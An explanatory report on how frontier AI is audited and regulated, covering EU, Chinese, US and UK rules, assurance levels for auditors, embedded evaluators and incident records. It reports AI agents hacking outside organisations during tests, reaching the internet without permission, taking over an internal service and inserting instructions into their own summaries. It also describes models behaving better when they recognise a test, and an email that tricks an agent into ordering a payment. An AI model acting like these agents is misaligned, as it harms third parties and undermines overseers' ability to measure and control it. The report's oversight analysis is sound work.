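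The provider produces all this evidence itself, but the European Commission has been able to check it since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which normally starts by requesting information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then demand corrections or have the model withdrawn from the market.

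Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the Commission to rely more on corrective orders than on fines in the first year. He argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

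The Commission has so far requested information, sending its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

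The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to the German-language news report *KI-Angriffe*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the two companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

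In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

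Four months is too short to judge an enforcement regime, and it makes sense to read a company's files before testing its models. But files alone would not have revealed Volkswagen's software or PIP's silicone. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office is at least studying how to do this. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside developers with employee-like access, and raises the question of who could grade these evaluators.

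China checks many AI services before they reach the public. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to assess the services' security and file with the authorities. Providers can run the tests themselves or hire someone else, and officials then run their own. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that local offices of the internet regulator were putting batches of questions to models and reviewing their training data. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

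The Chinese national standard for these tests sets a pass mark, which most Western rules lack. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless ones. The last requirement stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

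With 1,000 questions, the test separates good from bad scores quite well. A model that gives acceptable answers 88 percent of the time would have only about a 3 percent chance of passing. But much of the test concerns politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, so a model could pass and still be able to help someone carry out a cyberattack. The filing duty also leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

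No UK law requires frontier AI developers to submit to checks. The government's AI Security Institute tests many leading models, often before release, but it needs the developers' agreement and cannot block a model. The government gets skilled evaluators without waiting for legislation, but a developer can refuse access to the model that most needs testing. The government's 2025 plan on AI assurance favoured professional standards, and eventually certification, for individual private auditors because standards for the audits themselves were not yet mature.

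### The rules compared

| Rule | Who checks | Start | Main sanction | Does it cite an international standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and many products | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No, it relies on European standards |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The provider, with inspection by the Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model | No, providers can use a European code of practice |
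| California SB 53 | The developer | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Names none, but developers must describe how they use such standards |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | A registered auditor, if the company hires one | Registry in 2027; ban on unregistered auditors in 2029 | Removal of the auditor from the registry | Auditors' procedures must refer to applicable standards, including ISO's |
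| New York RAISE Act | The developer, which reports to a state office | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Makes none binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | Audits from 2028 | Civil penalties | Makes none binding |
| White House accord | The company and an auditor it hires | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | None | No |
| China's generative AI rules | The provider or a hired tester, then officials | August 2023 | Suspension of the service | No, testers use a national standard |
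| UK | A government institute, by agreement | 2023 | None | No |
| New York City's hiring software law | An independent auditor, every year | July 2023 | Up to $1,500 per violation | No |

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, is much narrower than the frontier AI laws, but it has been in force long enough to show how a compulsory AI audit can fail. Since July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

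The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If a tool selects 30 percent of male applicants and 21 percent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70. The law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio has still complied with the audit requirement, although it could face a discrimination suit under other laws.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably did not use such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, since it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. An outsider cannot tell from a website which employers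 have no tool, which have found a loophole and which are ignoring the law.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits. They concluded that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so the companies and auditors largely decided both questions themselves.

The city's enforcement did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least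 17 potential cases.

The fines may have been large enough. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a company that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe more than half a million dollars. But candidates rarely know that software has ranked them, or how, and the department mostly waited for them to complain, so it learned of few violations.

### What the newer laws fix

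The frontier AI laws make it much easier to tell who has to comply. Computing power and revenue are less open to interpretation than whether software "substantially assists" a decision, and few developers have revenue above $500 million. Officials in Illinois could list them and ask each for its audit. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are more like New York City's, because a provider can decide that its own system is exempt.

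California has also improved on New York City's treatment of auditors. The city barred auditors with a stake in the tool, but nobody licensed auditors or routinely reviewed their work. California will register auditors, specify what their reports must contain and be able to remove bad ones. However, its registry won't list the companies that have avoided an audit, and audited companies will still choose and pay their auditors unless the legislature adopts the proposal to have the state assign auditors.

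The EU has made it easier to report violations, though not for everyone. Employees and contractors of model providers can contact the AI Office anonymously. According to Help Net Security, the general complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, and only companies that build on a model can formally complain about those duties. This is less of a problem if officials look for violations without waiting for complaints. The comptroller's second look at 32 companies shows that they could start with few resources, since it needed no access to secret software. Officials could compare each developer's published promises with its release dates, model reports and incident notices.

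Neither Illinois's law nor the White House accord sets a general limit on the danger a model may pose. An auditor under either one can find that a company's controls work as intended, but a completed audit will not prove that a model is safe.

Many AI rules also apply mainly when a company releases a product, whereas the hacking incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to summarize the risks from internal use. The EU's AI Act exempts some research activities, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to show that the Act covers risk assessment during internal research.

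## Can auditors verify what a frontier AI developer says?

Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited every year from 2028, and the six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors much sooner. Both arrangements depend on outsiders being able to find out whether a developer's claims are true, but the developer holds nearly all the evidence and changes its models often.

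*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing frontier AI developers. In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, an independent party with access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They therefore have an interest in the field's growth, which makes the paper's long list of things an audit can miss more credible.

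### What an auditor would examine

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its employees use. An auditor would first examine the models and systems, for instance by trying to get a forbidden action past the monitor. The auditor could then check computing records for agents running on machines the monitor does not cover. Meeting minutes and interviews could help the auditor find out who is allowed to switch the monitor off, and whether anyone did so to meet a deadline.

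Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do harm before it is released, or even if it never is. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

A company could train or run a model without telling the auditor, and the auditor can rule this out only by accounting for nearly all of the company's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and the auditor can use the developer's records to account for 95 percent of their use over 90 days. The missing 5 percent amounts to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for the most capable models.

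Information about the company's decisions also helps the auditor judge other evidence. A safety report deserves less trust if its authors needed approval from the manager responsible for the release date.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels differ partly in how much access the auditor has to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access reveals all of them, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The last column gives the forecasts from January 2026.

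| Level | Duration | Typical access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attempts to break safeguards, document review, key interviews | Feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, computing records, safety documents, staff in several departments | Repetition of some internal tests, extensive attacks on safeguards, a check that the audited model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
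| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, relevant internal communications, authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, full computing accounts | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all infrastructure, physical sites at short notice | Checks on the hardware itself, several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

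An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring conflicts between a company's policies and its documents. Otherwise, the auditor largely relies on what the company says. For example, an auditor might find no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but someone with better methods might still get that help from it.

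At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect careless safety work, departures from policy in the areas they examine, and cherry-picked test results. But they assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a long-running effort to conceal a problem.

Reading a larger sample of files helps an auditor catch mistakes, but not deception. Suppose a company made 400 safety decisions in a year and broke its own rules in four of them. An auditor who reads 20 files at random has about a 19 percent chance of seeing at least one of the four, and reading 200 raises the chance to 94 percent. If the company has removed the four files from the archive, the chance is zero either way. The auditor then needs a second source of evidence, such as a log the company cannot alter or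 an employee who remembers the decision.

AAL-3 provides many such sources and should expose most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. It still depends on monitoring equipment that a very sophisticated cheat could compromise. AAL-4 is designed for a company that may be using great resources to cheat. It should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, though not an evasion technique that nobody has thought of. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

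"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At these levels, a developer that deliberately hides a dangerous model would have a good chance of passing its audit. The recommendation is still reasonable as a first step, because careless developers are also a danger and nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at the higher levels.

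Cost is a minor obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Most of the duties in California's SB 53 begin at $500 million in revenue, and even $5 million is 1 percent of that.

### How an accurate finding can mislead

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because the auditor treats one part as if it represented the whole.

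The simplest problem is that an auditor may test a version of the model that customers never use. Developers keep many versions of a model, with different training, safeguards and permissions. The auditor can send the same questions to the audited model and the deployed one and compare the pattern of answers. If one version answers "yes" to a question 60 percent of the time and the other 55 percent, about 1,500 answers from each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This test is inexpensive, but it covers only the deployments that the auditor knows about.

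A developer can also make a correct finding obsolete within days by changing settings. It may relax a filter, give the model internet access or send some users' questions to another model, without changing the model the auditor tested. OpenAI explains in a guide to outside evaluations that the software around a model, its "harness", affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Reports should therefore describe the setup and the claim it was meant to test. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

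An audit may not cover the developer's riskiest model. A public chatbot may have strong safeguards while the developer's researchers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions and access to internal systems. Even if the public service is well protected, someone who steals poorly secured weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

Safe parts can also form an unsafe system. Suppose one AI agent reads incoming email and another makes payments on the first one's instructions. Each may pass its own tests, but a criminal could send an email that tricks the first agent into ordering a payment. Conversely, good controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use. So an auditor has to test the combination that people use.

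Unlike pallets, AI models can often recognise a test, which makes them harder to audit. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

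If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured risk will be too low. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor will record violations in only 0.4 percent of tests. Running more tests will make that figure more precise but won't correct it. The developer may not have intended this, as Volkswagen's engineers did.

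Auditors can respond by making tests more realistic, reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or examining records of its real work. These records avoid the problem of artificial tests, although a model may also behave differently if it expects someone to read them. All three methods work better with access that ordinary customers don't have.

### What evaluators received before the September pledges

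Outside evaluators had some early access to models in 2025. OpenAI reported in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. It named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its partners. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, cyberattacks and other capabilities.

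Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and their contracts were usually confidential. Assessments concentrated on models and rarely covered safeguards or the company's safety culture. They also examined systems at a single point in time, although companies kept updating them.

METR has reviewed developers' own risk reports. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI models, METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. In a 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a review can show whether a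 company's argument is coherent, but the company still chose most of the evidence.

Developers also had some control over what METR published. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had assessed the dangers of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI checked the text before publication and asked METR to remove a comparison between an early draft and the published version of OpenAI's paper. METR agreed but told readers about the edit. It also said that its conclusions had not changed, which readers have to take on trust.

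METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR therefore does not depend on developers' fees, but it still needs their cooperation.

OpenAI reports that the UK's publicly funded AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in several cyber evaluations with the cyber safeguards switched off and internet access on. This setup measures what a model can do when nothing blocks it, which is useful for judging the worst case. It provides much less evidence about the risk from the ordinary product, whose safeguards would have to be tested separately.

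### Did AAL-2 arrive by mid-2026?

No auditor seems to have published an AAL-2 audit by mid-2026. A pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI may have come closest. The pilot assessed the risk from AI agents that these companies use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It went beyond released products and covered four competitors at once, but it covered only one kind of risk over one month. AAL-2 requires at least several months and a broader look at a company's practices.

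A later investigation was also short. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and one researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and eventually six. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as far worse than that of human researchers.

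The forecast was that AAL-2 would be feasible, not that anyone would do it, and it depended on investment in standard methods. In November, OpenAI told NPR that there were still no standards for evaluators who work inside a company (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That condition had evidently not been met, so the forecast was probably too optimistic by at least several months. However, Anthropic agreed in October to give METR much deeper access without waiting for new auditing technology, so the main obstacle may have been companies' unwillingness to open their files.

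### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the British research institute GovAI, argues that such evaluators can examine internal risks more deeply and more securely than evaluators who connect from outside. It recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disagreements.

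Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, where evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

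OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. The table compares three arrangements whose terms are fairly clear.

| Arrangement | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
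| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; it must confirm employees' statements unless Apollo can prove them independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, starting in early December 2026 | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

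METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the September promise. OpenAI's arrangements fall short of it, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will probably deter employees who want to report a problem discreetly.

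OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the programme with credible partners and with valuable investigations that nobody forced on OpenAI, but also sees it as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

OpenAI gave each assessor a separate task. Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, which makes it more of a contractor than an auditor. Even if all four assessments are good, they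 will not amount to an audit of OpenAI unless someone combines them and looks for anything they all missed.

The restriction on Transluce matters because the public already knows least about internal-only models. Transluce can report its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but outsiders will have to rely on that committee to act. Transluce also promises to publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected the audit's conclusions, so readers can judge how much the audit could have missed.

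By early November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Separately, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people with good access can evidently find problems that a large company has missed. But if these two had found none, that would have been much weaker evidence that the system was safe.

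### Objections and proposed remedies

**Secrecy.** Developers worry that an auditor's report could reveal how they train their models. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The information developers want to protect is sometimes the evidence needed to assess a risk. Auditors can publish a shortened report and give the full version to the board or a regulator. They can also tell readers whether a redaction matters. METR said in its report on the four companies that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

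**Security.** An auditor with access to a model's weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different secrets. But a developer that supplies the auditor's computer may be able to watch the audit and learn what the tests look for. Ideally, the auditor would test the model in a protected environment that neither side can spy on. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried software for this, though only on small systems outside normal operation.

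**There are too few expert auditors.** Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." They would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners. Auditors can use AI to read more, but the Hugging Face investigators found that their AI agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident, and auditors who use a developer's own model are also relying on the company they are investigating.

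Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialist qualifications in fields such as biology or security. A lead auditor could assemble a team from several organisations. Accreditation would help customers recognise competent auditors, but would not create many new ones quickly. If the entry requirements are too strict, the few existing organisations will face even less competition. New auditors also need real audits to learn from, so developers would have to give access to some auditors without a long record.

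Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, so even an evaluator that takes no money can fear losing its access. OpenAI gives Transluce computing power, equipment and workspace for its pilot, but no other payment. Anthropic pays for the work of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so a harsh report could endanger that business as well as the audit fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

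The usual remedies are disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop a company from shopping for lenient terms. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. A levy on all developers could fund audits, as long as the levy stayed the same after a bad report. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum working conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. AEF-1 gives readers a common way to compare audits, but a developer does not have to grant any of the conditions.

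**False reassurance.** The public has long expected auditors of company accounts to rule out fraud, although the auditors' task is more modest. Investors relied on Enron's audited accounts until the energy company collapsed in 2001. A headline that an AI company "passed its audit" could mislead people even more, because few readers would know what the auditor had tested. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, scope, assumptions and the changes that would invalidate it, but journalists and customers may ignore those details. Publishing findings without an overall verdict would be safer at AAL-1.

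This objection is also stronger against some uses of audits than others. The three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring was useful because it found weaknesses that OpenAI could fix, but it would have been much less useful as grounds for a certificate. Lawmakers who attach legal benefits to an audit, as California has done to a limited degree, need much stronger assurance than a company does when it only wants to find its own mistakes.

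### Who would audit the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to inspect frontier AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They base the proposal on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. PCAOB inspectors select some of an accounting firm's past audits and review the evidence behind them. Government approval would give the new body's standards public authority, while the body could act faster than a ministry.

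The PCAOB's experience suggests that an overseer of frontier AI auditors would find many deficient audits. In 2023, its staff identified serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. In those audits, the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions, though the accounts were not necessarily wrong. The figure is also inflated because inspectors chose many of the audits for their apparent risk. But financial auditing is a mature profession with detailed standards, and frontier AI auditors have far less to guide them.

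An overseer of AI auditors would also need access to developers' secrets. If it only read the auditors' files, it could discover that an auditor had skipped a test but not that the developer had supplied the wrong model. Repeating a few tests independently, as the second team did in Gujarat, would be a stronger check. There are only a handful of developers, so the overseer could repeat part of every major audit each year. It would need to do so soon after the original audit, unless the developer preserved the exact model and settings.

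### Private auditors or state inspectors?

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight. Governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and frontier AI changes faster than most agencies can. Private auditing also keeps the government from becoming the only judge of a technology it may want to use or control for its own purposes.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving governments a larger share of the work. It examines nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies tended to be more involved where possible harm to outsiders was severe, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify or markets were concentrated. For aircraft, public bodies help to design the checks, gather evidence and judge it. For radio equipment,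 private assessors do most of this and the public body supervises them.

Frontier AI resembles aircraft on most of these points. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require grey-box or white-box access. Under public supervision, private auditors could check governance and security and run black-box tests. The researchers show how countries have divided such work, but they did not measure which division prevented more harm. Public involvement also does not guarantee independence. American aviation officials had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing itself before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

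A state inspector's greatest advantage is legal power. METR and Transluce had to negotiate for access, and a developer that dislikes their reports can decline to renew the arrangement, but it cannot lawfully dismiss an inspector that way. Governments also hold classified knowledge about weapons and foreign spies, which an auditor may need to judge whether a model's help is dangerous or its security is adequate. Not every public body has that legal power, however, and the UK's AISI depends on developers' consent much as METR does.

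The European Commission's power to appoint independent experts combines legal access with private expertise, and the experts don't depend on the developer to hire them again. But the Commission needs enough of its own staff to choose the experts, challenge their conclusions and notice what they miss. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

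## What inspection and incident records exist for frontier AI?

Records of past failures help auditors and state inspectors decide where to look. US port officials can calculate how often wood packaging is infested because they inspect some shipments at random and record the clean ones too. No developer or government seems to publish comparable records for frontier AI.

The public does have a growing number of incident reports. They resemble border interceptions, since each begins when someone notices that an AI agent did something it had no permission to do. But agents don't pass through a border where an official could stop them. Detection depends on whatever monitoring the developer or the target runs, and the developer usually writes the report.

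### Four sources and their blind spots

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Cases that staff notice and the company decides to publish | Usually none | Cases nobody searched for or the company thought minor |
| Official tests | Unsanctioned actions in a government's own test runs | The number of runs | Behaviour on other tasks or with other safeguards |
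| Findings by outsiders | Breaches that a target, tester or reviewer discovers | None for targets, sometimes a fixed set of runs for testers | Breaches of poorly monitored targets, and events outside a reviewer's access |
| Press disclosures | Cases that reach a journalist through a leak, a victim or a public document | None | Cases without a source or a news angle |

OpenAI has the most explicit system for publishing its own cases. It introduced the system on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then investigate. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline. According to The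 Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face would have been a complex case. The most serious incidents may therefore take longest to reach the public.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August for the incidents in the first six reports, so the public learned of them 38 to 114 days later. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc", and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. The number of incidents also depends on how they are counted, since one of the six reports covers 27 separate cases in which a model inserted unrelated instructions into its own task summaries.

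After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also began searching its old records. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* puts the records at 50 petabytes and the cost of searching them at more than $500,000 a day, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

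The ratio of those 100 organisations to the billions of training and evaluation runs under review, fewer than one per ten million, means very little. One run can affect several organisations and many runs can affect the same one, most runs may have had no chance to reach an outside system, and the search was unfinished. A notice also does not confirm that anyone's system was compromised, because OpenAI sends one whenever it sees a potential vulnerability, as TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* explains.

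It is harder to agree on what counts as unauthorised access than on whether a beetle found in an inspection is alive. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes what OpenAI's models did at four Australian agencies, which could count as anywhere from one to four incidents depending on the definition. At Services Australia, a model clearly got into a non-public system. At the Victorian health department, it is unclear whether the information should have been accessible, because this depends on the agency's own policy. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and the downloaded material appears to have been public.

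Press records have the same problems and others. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw mostly on news reports, so their entries, like border interceptions, can increase merely because more people are looking. But press coverage can also force a company to act. OpenAI announced its framework after reports that its agents had written to external websites in breach of safety controls, and after critics had asked why it had not disclosed this sooner.

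### Who found the 2026 incidents, and how long it took

| Case | When it happened | Who found it | When the affected party heard from those running the AI | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June, US time | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a review of old runs | 10 September | 24 September |
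| Tests by the UK's AISI | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July | Before AISI's publication | 4 August |

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, detected it before OpenAI did. OpenAI states in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators then found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection if its agents had not also misbehaved on its own systems, or if Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack.

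OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating in unintended ways and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, yet the leaders of incident response did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began. Each of these signals could have been entered in a shared record as a near miss.

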